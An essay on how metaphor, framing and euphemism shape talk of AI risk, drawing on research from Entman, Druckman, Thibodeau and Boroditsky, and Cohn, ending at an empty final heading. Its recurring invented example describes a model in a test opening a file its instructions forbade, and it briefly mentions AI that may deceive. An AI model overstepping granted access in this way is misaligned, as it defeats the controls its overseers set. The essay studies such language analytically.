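# Metaphor and euphemism in talk of AI risk and the AI arms race

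## What framing, metaphor and euphemism are

Framing is presenting an issue in a way that emphasises some aspects over others, and so suggests a cause, a judgement or a remedy. Metaphor and euphemism are two common ways to do this. People use them on any contested subject, including the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Writers disagree about how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control, and about whether the United States and China are in an arms race to build the most powerful ones. The use of words such as "race", "guardrails", "rogue" and "alignment" (the effort to make a system's behaviour match what people intend) is part of that argument.

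### The texts and their readers

The companies that build the largest AI models write many of the texts at issue. A company publishes a system card with a new model to report its capabilities, the tests it went through and the risks that remain. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Incident reports, written by the companies or by outside investigators, describe something that went wrong. Executives also publish long essays about where the technology is heading. Governments, defence ministries and policy institutes publish strategy papers, and politicians give speeches about winning a race.

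Researchers, journalists, officials and business customers read these documents directly. Most other people probably encounter the wording in news stories that repeat a phrase from a system card or speech. The writers usually have something to gain. A company hopes to sell the model whose dangers it describes, and a strategy paper often includes a request for money or authority. These interests are a reason to examine the wording, though they don't make it dishonest.

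### Frames

The usual definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993). To frame a matter is to pick out some parts of it and make them "more salient", or easier to notice, understand or remember. Framing can be used to define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as their cause and as atheistic aggressors, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

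An invented example shows how single sentences can do the four jobs. Suppose a system card reads, "During a test, the model opened a file that its instructions told it to leave alone." This sentence reports some sort of problem but leaves nearly everything else open. Suppose also that all the details in the following versions are true.

- Defect: "During a test, an error in the access settings left a restricted file open to the model, and engineers have corrected the error."
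- Disobedience: "During a test, the model defied a direct order and helped itself to a forbidden file."
- Carelessness: "Two weeks before launch, managers let a test go ahead although staff had warned them that a restricted file lay open to the model."

| Version | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | A wrong setting | An engineering slip | Minor, hardly anyone to blame | Correct the setting |
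| Disobedience | A system that ignores orders | Something in the model | The model behaved badly | Retrain it, restrain it or keep it off the market |
| Carelessness | A company that runs known risks | Managers in a hurry | The managers were at fault | Outside inspection or legal liability |

Only the defect version states its remedy. Readers have to infer the others, though most would not find that hard. Entman allows for this, since a sentence may perform several of the four functions or none, and a frame need not include them all.

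Entman places frames in the writer, the reader and the surrounding culture as well as in the text, and warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience. Somebody who has distrusted technology companies for years may read the defect version and conclude that the managers were careless. A close reading can therefore establish how a document presents a matter, but finding out whether the presentation changes anyone's mind takes evidence about readers.

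### Metaphor and historical analogy

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. The target is the thing described, and the source is the thing whose vocabulary is used to describe it. In "the AI race", the target is the development of AI and the source is a race.

The linguist George Lakoff (1993), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, described a metaphor as a mapping, a set of correspondences between a source and a target. The standard example is love (the target) understood as a journey (the source). The lovers correspond to travellers, their relationship to a vehicle, their shared goals to destinations and their difficulties to obstacles on the road. When one of them says "we're stuck", people can apply what they know about stuck vehicles. Travellers can try to get the vehicle moving, sit in it and give up on arriving, or get out and leave it, and each option has a counterpart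 in the relationship. On Lakoff's account, people take a pattern of reasoning from the source as well as vocabulary.

Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System* that every metaphor highlights some aspects of its target and hides others, and generally hides more than it highlights. Talking about ideas as commodities ("he won't buy that") highlights their commercial value but obscures how they come into being and die out, which talking about them as people ("the father of the hydrogen bomb") makes plain.

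The European Parliament's briefing *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) applies the same idea to AI policy. It argues that the field's metaphors stress competition at the expense of cooperation, and that the term "artificial intelligence" itself rests on a metaphor because it borrows the name of a human quality. *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research on the blog Making Science Public, found no academic study devoted to the metaphors in "guardrails" and "alignment" as used in talk of AI safety. It does report a response by Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy, to a headline in which the head of the AI company Anthropic warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails are any help on a dangerous path, or whether one ought to take a different path. The joke works because the headline's metaphor includes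 a path and guardrails but leaves out other routes.

A historical analogy is an explicit comparison with a past case, used to infer what will happen or what to do. An example is "The United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, so it should build advanced AI through a single government programme." Unlike the metaphor of a "race", this analogy refers to a specific past case, so a critic can check whether the historical record supports the inference. Scholars do not always distinguish analogies from metaphors. Matthijs Maas, for example, described his 2023 catalogue of 55 analogies for AI as a review of "AI metaphors".

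### Euphemism, dysphemism and jargon

A metaphor relates two subjects, while a euphemism replaces a word, though one phrase can do both. In *Euphemism and Language Change*, the linguist Kate Burridge defines euphemisms as sweet-sounding, or at least inoffensive, alternatives to expressions that speakers would rather not use on a given occasion. Many are simply kind, such as "pass away" for "die". Burridge separately discusses euphemisms that speakers use to mislead, with several examples from the military. "Collateral damage" and "surgical strikes" play down killing and psychologically distance the people responsible from what they did.

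Scholars disagree about whether a euphemism must be intentional. Jing-Schmidt compares several definitions in *Euphemism*. Deborah Cameron's requires that the speaker use the term deliberately to soften or avoid unpleasant associations. The Oxford English Dictionary's requires only that a more favourable expression replace a harsher but more precise one. The dictionary's definition is easier to apply to a system card or a strategy paper, because a reader can compare the wording with plainer alternatives but can't see how it was chosen.

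Dysphemism is the opposite of euphemism: the use of a harsher or more alarming expression where a neutral one exists. Grammarphobia's *On dysphemism and euphemism* (2016) gives the example of "death tax" for "estate tax". Keith Allan (2016), in *Pragmatics in language change and lexical creativity*, calls the neutral term an orthophemism. In the invented case of the restricted file, "unplanned file access" would be a euphemism, "theft" a dysphemism, and "opened a file against its instructions" close to neutral.

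A word is a euphemism or dysphemism only if there is a plainer or more neutral expression for the same thing, and critics of AI writing can easily forget to check for one. "Extinction" is alarming, but it is also the plain word when a writer means the death of every human being, and someone who calls it a dysphemism is really disputing the forecast. "Incident" is softer than "break-in" but covers far more, so a report that groups break-ins with power failures under "incidents" may simply need the wider term.

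Burridge describes jargon as the language peculiar to a trade, profession or other group. Some of it only saves time. The hamburger industry uses "autocondimentation" to distinguish the customer's right to salt the burger from the kitchen's decision to do it, though Burridge observes that the distinction doesn't require Latin and Greek roots, which also lend the business a certain dignity. Plenty of AI jargon has nothing unpleasant to soften, such as "token", which means a small piece of text that a model processes. Jargon shades into euphemism when it hides something unpleasant from outsiders, as when a company calls dismissals an "RIF", for "reduction in force". An expression that two engineers use as shorthand can obscure its subject in a press release, and Burridge doubts that any expression is a euphemism for everybody.

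### Two kinds of framing effect

A framing effect occurs when the way a message presents an issue changes what people think or choose. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist James Druckman (2001) distinguished two kinds. In an equivalency effect, people respond differently when a message states the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. In an emphasis effect, they respond differently when it emphasizes different relevant considerations.

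The best-known equivalency experiment is by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both programmes would save 200 people on average, and 72 per cent of the group took the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 per cent took the certain option. A system card could create a similar contrast by reporting either that a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests or that it complied with two.

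Druckman's example of emphasis is a Ku Klux Klan rally. People who hear about it as a question of free speech tend to be more tolerant of it than people who hear about it as a question of public safety, though neither group has the facts wrong. The versions of the file story also differ in emphasis, because the carelessness version includes a warning and a launch date that the others leave out. The same is true of most of the disputed words in AI writing. "Race" and "development", for example, are not logically equivalent.

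The distinction affects what a critic can fairly object to. If people reverse a preference because "saved" has become "die", their choice seems to rest on something arbitrary. If they change their minds because they notice a new consideration, they may be reasoning well, and the worry is about who chose that consideration and what else they left out. Druckman adds that researchers sometimes claim equivalence too quickly. For example, Americans have supported help for "poor people" and opposed it for "people on welfare", but the two phrases do not refer to the same group. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of the experimental literature, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) find the division useful but too coarse. They sort frames by the element of language that changes, such as a label, a metaphor or a grammatical form.

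### Why wording might matter more here, and the case that it does not

Readers may rely more on the wording of a description when it concerns AI risk, because they have fewer ways to check it. Someone who hears that a mountain road is "challenging" can ask other drivers, look up the accident figures or go and see it. AI is new, so readers have little experience to compare with what they are told. Some of the harms have not happened yet, so there is no record of them. And many of the tests take place inside AI companies, on models that few outsiders can examine in full.

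Research on framing gives this argument partial support. Flusberg and colleagues hold that metaphors are especially useful for guiding thought about complex, abstract issues, because such issues don't bring a clear structure to mind. But their review also cites a 2002 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) by Sopory and Dillard, which put the average persuasive advantage of metaphor over literal language at a correlation of 0.07, or about half of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single, novel metaphor, early on, about a subject the audience already knew. If familiarity with the subject helps, metaphors about AI should be less persuasive because AI is new. The result combines several conditions, though, so it can't show how much of the difference familiarity accounts for.

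Another, more general objection is that competent readers respond to the substance rather than the wording. Druckman, after reviewing the evidence up to 2001, concluded that people mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Equivalency effects tended to shrink or disappear when people thought briefly about the decision or had to give a reason for it. In one of Druckman's experiments, students answered the disease problem with the programmes labelled either neutrally or with the names of the American political parties. Under neutral labels, 68 per cent chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 24 per cent when they were described as deaths, a gap of 44 percentage points. When the certain option carried the name of the student's own party, the figures were 74 and 59 per cent, a gap of 15 points. Experiments on emphasis effects by Thomas Nelson,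 Zoe Oxley and their colleagues suggested that people consciously weigh the considerations a frame presents, rather than simply absorbing whichever one they heard last.

This may be less reassuring for readers of AI documents. The students could rely on a party label, though Druckman grants that doing so may open them to manipulation by the party. Technical claims about AI models seldom come with such a familiar cue. Readers may instead rely on the reputation of the company or author, which is reasonable if the reputation is deserved.

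Flusberg and colleagues defend readers on different grounds, arguing that it is often sensible to respond to wording because a writer's choice of words is itself information. David Mandel, for instance, proposed that people in the disease experiment take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, so the options would not be equivalent for them. Adding the word "exactly" removed the effect in Mandel's study, although other experiments have produced conflicting results. This defence assumes that the writer chose the words because they fitted the facts. Someone who reads "unplanned file access" in a system card can usually only guess whether the phrase was chosen by an engineer trying to be accurate or by a lawyer trying to limit liability.

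## How a metaphor carries conclusions from one subject to another

People draw a conclusion from a metaphor in four steps: they pick a source, match its parts to the target, highlight some features while hiding others, and carry inferences from the source to the target. They take these steps all at once and usually without noticing, but separating them makes it easier to find where a conclusion came from and check whether it follows.

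### "Guardrails"

In writing about AI, "guardrails" can refer to training that makes a model refuse certain requests, a filter that blocks some of its answers, a company's terms of use or a law. The metaphor's source is the steel barrier along the edge of a road, which nearly everybody has seen. Sources tend to be more concrete and familiar than their targets, according to the summary of the theory in *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages*. A metaphor doesn't work if the audience doesn't know its source. In *Hunting for AI metaphors*, the metaphor researcher Brigitte Nerlich (2024) recalls describing a book as "pop-tart philosophy" to a German friend who had never seen a pop-tart and had no idea what she meant.

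The next step is to match the parts.

| On the road | In talk of AI |
|---|---|
| The road | The course of a conversation, a product or a whole industry |
| The vehicle | The AI system |
| The driver | The user, the company or the government |
| The drop beyond the edge | Harm |
| The guardrail | A refusal, a filter, a company rule or a law |
| The crash | Anything from a rude answer to a catastrophe |

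The guardrail metaphor leaves open who the driver is. If a company advertises a chatbot with guardrails, the customer is the driver and the company built the rail. If an executive calls for guardrails on the industry, the companies are the drivers and the government is supposed to build the rail. Two people can therefore agree that AI needs guardrails when one wants a better filter and the other wants a law.

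The guardrail metaphor highlights a kind of safety that doesn't get in ordinary users' way, since a careful driver may never touch a guardrail. It leaves out speed, even though a barrier that stops a car at 50 miles an hour may fail at 100, and brakes and speed limits also prevent crashes. It also leaves out the destination, because a rail follows whatever road is there. Nor does it show who builds the rail. A highway authority usually installs the rails on public roads, following a standard that engineers have tested by driving vehicles into barriers, whereas AI companies often design, install and test their own. The metaphor also hides the fact that some users work hard to get past a model's refusals, since drivers hardly ever aim for the rail.

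People then draw conclusions from the road metaphor. If there is a drop beside the road, the obvious response is to put up a barrier and keep driving. Hardly anyone concludes that the road should close or asks, as Stilgoe did, about a different path. Someone who wants to halt the development of more powerful models has to argue against the metaphor before making the case for a halt.

Some of the inferences are sound. A shop may want its chatbot to stay off medical advice, and a filter for that purpose resembles a guardrail. Most customers never encounter it, which the shop can check by counting how many harmless questions the filter blocks. The resemblance is weaker where the danger grows with the system's general ability, because there may be no edge along which to put a barrier. Highway guardrails also support an inference that speakers seldom draw. Engineers install them where hitting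 the rail would do less damage than leaving the road, but hitting it is still a crash, so the metaphor implies that a company with guardrails is promising milder accidents.

Putting "We have added guardrails" into literal words helps to show what it omits. The literal version might be "we trained the model to refuse requests for help with explosives, and in testing it still gave help in so many cases out of a thousand", which needs a failure rate that the original sentence doesn't give. However, someone who has seen the word "guardrails" hundreds of times may take it to mean "safety measures" without thinking of a road.

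### "Frontier"

Companies and governments call the most capable AI systems "frontier models". The metaphor comes from the edge of settled territory, where newcomers find land and danger before much law is in place. According to Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the word emphasises to policymakers new abilities, risks that researchers understand less well, opportunity, and perhaps a wild space with little organised oversight. It obscures the fact that people generally already lived beyond the frontier. With AI, their counterparts might be the writers and artists whose work companies used as training data.

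In a 2024 paper on the harms of the term "frontier AI", Gina Helfrich objected to it on two main grounds. She argued that its promoters used it to draw attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that the word is tied to a history of colonial conquest. The first objection is about the category more than the word, since a government could focus on catastrophe just as easily under the heading "most capable models". The second depends on what the word brings to mind. "Frontier" has long been used for the leading edge of research, and few people think of settlers when they hear "the frontiers of medicine". Still, "the most capable models" would describe the same systems without the colonial association, so writers would lose little by giving up "frontier".

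The choice of word can matter more in a statute. Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts meant by "frontier AI".

### Fifty-five analogies and five places where they act

Maas sorts the 55 analogies in the review into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box, a trick), how it works (an optimisation process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a "mind child"), how it is used (an adviser, a weapon, "the new electricity"), and its side effects (such as pollution). The total depends on a broad definition of analogy, since the list includes "software", "labor substitute" and "generator of legal uncertainty", which most people would call plain descriptions.

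The most useful part of the list is the policy concerns that Maas sets beside each entry, because they show how much the inferences can differ. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box," which suggests that nobody can understand how a system works, with "organism," which suggests that its development and function can be studied like an animal's. Maas adds that "black box" can also draw attention away from the people whose decisions and values went into the system.

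According to Maas, such comparisons affect policymaking at five stages, the first of which comes before any policy exists. At this stage they influence what people invent. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union in the 1950s, philosophers rejected the comparison of people with machines on ideological grounds, and research turned away from thinking machines and towards computers as "tools to think with". At the second stage, comparisons affect who studies a technology. For instance, the likeness between software code and legal text drew in legal scholars.

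The third stage is the political agenda. Campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines gained support by dwelling on the injuries, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". At the fourth stage, when officials are working out a policy, the comparison influences which tools they consider. If AI systems are "products", product-safety law seems the natural choice, though it may not cover risks that arise during development or harms to fundamental rights that don't resemble a consumer's injury. The American military's treatment of "cyberspace" as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

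The last stage is legislation and the courts. In lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training images. Critics answered that a model is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A collage may infringe copyright, but taking measurements probably doesn't. The choice of metaphor also affects who is liable when a chatbot produces unlawful speech. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court that sees a chatbot as a kind of search engine might extend some of that protection to the company, while a court that sees it as a provider of its own content would leave the company liable.

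The court cases are the most convincing of these, because lawyers state the comparison openly and the legal result depends on it. It is harder to tell what the metaphor contributed in the histories. The American military had many other reasons to set up a cyber command and might have done so whatever metaphor people used. Isolating a metaphor's effect requires changing the metaphor while keeping everything else the same.

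### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

The best-known experiments are by Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*. Participants read a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. The statistics were the same in both versions. When participants suggested what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group's suggestions favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group's. The rest favoured social reform. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly everyone pointed to the statistics, and only 3 per cent named the metaphor.

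The researchers ran four more experiments to find out how this happened. In the second, the two reports differed by a single word ("beast" or "virus"), and the gap was about the same, at 71 to 54 per cent. In the third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. The gap disappeared, so having the word in mind was not enough. In the fourth, people chose one of four topics to look into, and 40 per cent of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. In the fifth, the metaphor came at the end of the report and had no detectable effect. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what comes after it. For example, a reader with a beast in mind understands "the city's defense systems have weakened" differently from a reader thinking of a virus.

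The one-word metaphor moved support for enforcement by about 18 percentage points, compared with a gap of 8 points between Republicans and everyone else. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a follow-up by the same researchers, found an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the design had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had increased support for enforcement, the virus metaphor had reduced it, or both. They added a version in which crime was "a problem", and another set of texts without supporting phrases such as "defense systems". Participants ranked five policies, and each person's score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two. None of the four experiments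 showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, were too small to detect a slight effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026 people, in which the average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

The first two of these experiments also measured opinions before the reading, and support for enforcement rose afterwards whatever the wording. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime is enough to have this effect. However, the ranking before the reading concerned the country's top ten cities, and the one afterwards concerned a single city with fast-rising crime, so people may have been answering two different questions.

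Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). Both teams had counted one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, as enforcement, because people in an earlier survey had rated it 59 on a scale where 100 meant pure enforcement. A new group rated it 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, people who read the beast metaphor in the fourth Dutch-led experiment were 4.9 percentage points more inclined to enforcement than those who read the virus metaphor. A new experiment with 526 people had a gap of 5.1 points.

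This result deserves some suspicion because it appears only after researchers reclassify one answer out of five, and under the old classification the combined data leaned slightly the other way. But the reply included another experiment that avoids this problem by offering 521 people just two policies, more street patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61 per cent of the beast readers and 53 per cent of the virus readers, a difference that is statistically significant, though not by much. If the effect is real, it is less than half the size of the original one, and it no longer compares well with the effect of politics. In the same experiment 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between beast and virus readers.

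In the 2015 paper, people who matched policies to metaphors agreed more about which policies fit the beast than about which fit the virus, perhaps because English speakers also talk of *fighting* a virus. The conclusions people draw from a metaphor depend on what they already believe about its source.

### How large the effects are, and when they appear

*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) compared both metaphors with neutral wording. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans read an invented news article that described American efforts to cut emissions as a war, a race or simply an issue. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about a race, and were more willing to change their behaviour. The neutral readers tended to fall in between, so "race" did no better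 than plain language and may have done worse. We can't infer much from this about the "AI race", because the opponent there is a rival country and not the problem itself.

War metaphors don't affect everyone alike. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) found that war metaphors alarmed Republicans but that Democrats were more likely to act. *War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018) had already argued that blanket judgments of such metaphors are misguided because their consequences depend so much on context.

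The broadest estimate comes from *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), which pooled 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical message on a political topic with a non-metaphorical one, a requirement that excluded the 2011 crime experiments. The average effect was d = 0.11, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). If the answers follow a bell curve, about 54 per cent of the people who read the metaphor would score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if the metaphor had no effect.

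The average combines two sorts of study with very different results. When researchers changed metaphorical words, as in the crime reports, d was 0.04, or roughly 52 per cent in the same terms. When they changed the whole approach of a message, d was 0.22, or about 59 per cent. An article can cover an election as a game, for instance, by concentrating on who leads the polls, without using the phrase "neck and neck". But an article about polls also contains different information from one about policies, which probably explains some of the larger effect. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that extended metaphors persuade better than single words.

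Brugman and colleagues found that metaphors had larger effects on beliefs (0.29), such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, than on attitudes (0.10), such as support for a policy. They found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. Whole-message metaphors had about half as much effect on science and education topics as on others, which suggests they may also do less to change opinions on AI. The true effects may be smaller than these figures, because studies in journals reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers (0.13 against 0.05), although that difference could be due to chance.

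So a metaphor is most likely to have an effect when it comes early and the rest of the text builds on it, and it is more likely to affect what readers believe than what they will do. The experiments may understate its influence. Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure in each study, whereas people who follow AI news may read "race" or "guardrails" every day for years. Readers in the 2011 experiments also looked for information that suited the metaphor, which could compound a small initial effect. The experimental metaphors may also be rather mild. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors examined by critical discourse analysts, who study how power works in real texts, were typically more negative and extreme than those in experiments.

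### Analogies as evidence about AI risk

People can also use a comparison openly, as a reason to believe something. In a 2024 essay, *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett objected that people offer analogies as if they were arguments, and that a vivid comparison gives the impression of a credible model of future AI when no such model exists.

Maas's catalogue supports the case against arguing from metaphor, because two of its comparisons lead to different expectations. If advanced AI is an alien, we should expect it to be incomprehensible and perhaps deceptive. If it is a mind child, we might expect it to take after its parents. Both comparisons have some basis, since the inner workings of these systems are unlike a human brain but their training data is largely human writing. To choose between them, we would need to know how trained systems behave and why, and we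 could then argue from that knowledge directly, without either metaphor.

The usual reply is that there is no neutral vocabulary. Nerlich calls "learning", "neural network" and "intelligence" root metaphors, so deeply embedded in the subject that people no longer notice them. In their 2024 review, Flusberg and colleagues treat framing as unavoidable because every message has to be put one way rather than another. The Regulatory Review reports that Maas thinks regulators and courts probably have to compare AI with earlier technologies. Calling AI "just software" is also an analogy, even if the speaker refuses all others.

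Everyone does have to borrow words, but that doesn't make the borrowed conclusions true, so most of Barnett's objection still holds. An analogy counts as evidence when whatever produced the outcome in the old case is also present in the new one.

A dispute described by Maas illustrates how to check whether two subjects share a cause. Researchers have argued over whether to publish AI work that others could misuse. Some have compared this with computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because somebody can then write a patch. But if an AI system can be used to exploit the trust people place in a voice or a document, there may be no patch, or only a slow and expensive one. The analogy fails as a prediction here, but it is still useful for identifying what to investigate, which is how quickly and cheaply defenders can respond. The same test applies to the comparison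 with nuclear weapons. The AI researcher Stella Biderman, whom Nerlich quotes, rejected that comparison, arguing that rules modelled on nuclear controls would shield technology companies from competition without stopping people from building powerful AI.

Analogies are much better for suggesting what could go wrong than for showing how likely it is. A writer can reasonably use one to explain how a system might pursue the wrong goal, but needs a further argument to conclude that the probability of disaster is high or low.

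### From crystal balls to funhouse mirrors, 2024 to 2026

The favoured metaphors for AI have been changing. In August 2024 Nerlich used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help sort the metaphors then in circulation, and she repeated the exercise with metaphors from the academic literature of 2025. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* compares the two lists. The first was full of images of magic and helpfulness, such as crystal balls, oracles, wizards, digital assistants and Swiss army knives. The second included distorting funhouse mirrors, "theft-tech" built on other people's knowledge, and a "colonizing loudspeaker".

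Nerlich describes this as a move from the magical to the material and from individual use to social systems. The second change has consequences for policy. If AI is an assistant, a bad result looks like the responsibility of the user, who should have given better instructions or checked the work. If AI pollutes, the natural response is to regulate the polluter. Additions to the post in early 2026 record a partial reversal, with models described as "interactive, tunable libraries" and agents as "aeroplanes for the mind". Some people had also begun to object that stock criticisms, such as that models invent references, no longer applied to current ones.

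This difference may not reflect much change in public thinking. The 2024 list came from public talk, much of it marketing and early enthusiasm, while the 2025 list came from scholars, many of whom study AI in order to criticise it. Critical metaphors also predate 2025. The "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without understanding them, dates from 2021, and Nerlich's own collection of April 2024 already included snake oil, a drunk intern and an oil spill in the information ecosystem. Making Science Public also reports that metaphors gathered from the American public became warmer and more human-like after ChatGPT arrived.

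## How euphemism and abstraction keep harm out of view

People usually worry that euphemisms mislead an audience, which may not realise that "collateral damage" includes dead civilians. Carol Cohn's *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), a study of nuclear strategists, argues that euphemisms may also affect the people who use them. Scholars of nuclear politics still assign it to their students.

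### A year among nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and work out the theory behind American nuclear strategy. Cohn liked many of them and didn't find them cold-blooded, and she wanted to know how such people could talk so calmly about killing millions. To find out, she spent a year at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, interviewing students and talking with analysts.

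She first noticed how clean the vocabulary was. A "clean bomb" gets more of its energy from fusion than from fission, so it releases less radiation and more blast. A "countervalue attack" is an attack on cities. In a "surgically clean" strike, one side attacks only the other's weapons and command centres. Official estimates of the deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

Other terms came from home and farm. Missiles sat in "silos", and the crew of a Trident submarine called its missile compartment "the Christmas tree farm". A "bus" delivered the warheads, which landed in a pattern called a "footprint". The president's annual plan for producing nuclear weapons was "the shopping list". Cohn thought ordinary abstraction alone would have kept the subject at a distance, and suspected that the domestic words also made the weapons seem tame. During a submarine tour, an officer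 asked visitors if they wanted to reach through a hole and "pat the missile". The lectures were also full of sexual imagery, but Cohn warned against inferring the speakers' motives from it, because it came from a wider culture.

Then Cohn learned the language, and enjoyed it. The words were quick and funny (submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems"), and using them gave her a feeling of control. The more of these conversations she had, the less nuclear war frightened her. For a while she tried asking well-informed questions in plain English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to their terms, they gave her long, serious answers, but she could no longer say what she wanted to. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which means a balance between the two sides' weapons. She found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days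 without thinking about the people they would burn.

### Weapons as the reference point

Cohn came to believe that euphemisms were only part of the problem. Her best example is a 1985 magazine article by Charles Krauthammer about an arms-control proposal to limit every missile to a single warhead. It takes roughly two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. An attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. Krauthammer concluded that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed". That is correct if we count missiles, but a thousand nuclear explosions have just devastated the victim's country, while the attacker's is untouched.

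If each missile instead carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five of the other side's missiles. Analysts said that such missiles created an "incentive to strike first", meaning that the side that fired first would come out ahead in missiles, whatever it hoped to gain from a war. Cohn concluded that the language took weapons, not people, as its reference point, so human deaths were "collateral" to its subject.

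Krauthammer could reply that strategists count missiles to protect people. The victim can retaliate with the 500 surviving missiles, and an attacker who knows this has a reason not to start. Cohn doesn't really answer this argument. Her criticism is stronger against the habit of treating the missile count as the only question, which makes anyone who asks about the dead seem to be changing the subject.

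She also doubted that better words would help much. If strategists had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage", they would still be discussing "limited nuclear war", a model with calm, well-informed players and reliable communications that no real war was likely to resemble. By the end of the article she suspected that the language mostly served to justify decisions officials had made for other reasons. This is hard to reconcile with her opening claim that it played a central role in allowing strategists to think and act as they did. Both may be true if the vocabulary changes the analysts but has little effect on what governments buy and deploy.

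Cohn's account is one person's testimony, and she arrived already horrified by nuclear weapons. That year she learned a new vocabulary, but she also gained new colleagues, new theories and flattering access to people who knew presidents, any of which could have changed her thinking.

### Larkin's reassessment, and the case for short neutral terms

Colleen Larkin (2025) describes a similar experience in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. She first read Cohn as an undergraduate in 2016, later became a researcher in nuclear strategy, and stopped noticing the jargon. At meetings she has sometimes felt frustrated with newcomers who recoil from it, though she now thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response. Her experience supports Cohn's, but it isn't independent evidence, because she had known what to look for since she was 19.

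Larkin is more forgiving than Cohn. She says that every field has an insider language, that most people in hers want to reduce nuclear dangers, and that anyone who works on the subject every day probably needs to compartmentalise to some degree. The jargon doesn't always suppress the moral question either. The closest Larkin has seen nuclear professionals come to a fistfight was over the civilians who might die in a "limited" exchange. She lists as questions for future research whether sanitised language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons and how exactly it distorts their decisions, so the most important causal claim in Cohn's article was still a hypothesis nearly four decades later.

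The need for short, neutral terms is a serious objection to some criticism of euphemism. An epidemiologist comparing two vaccination plans can't describe every death in full, but can use a term such as "excess deaths" to count them and choose the plan with fewer. A short, neutral term can still mention death, though, as "excess deaths" does. "Civilian deaths" does too, and it is as short as "collateral damage". "Collateral damage" also covers buildings, and a planner sometimes needs that wider meaning. But when the planner is talking only about people, neither brevity nor neutrality is a reason to prefer it.

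### What milder wording does to judgements

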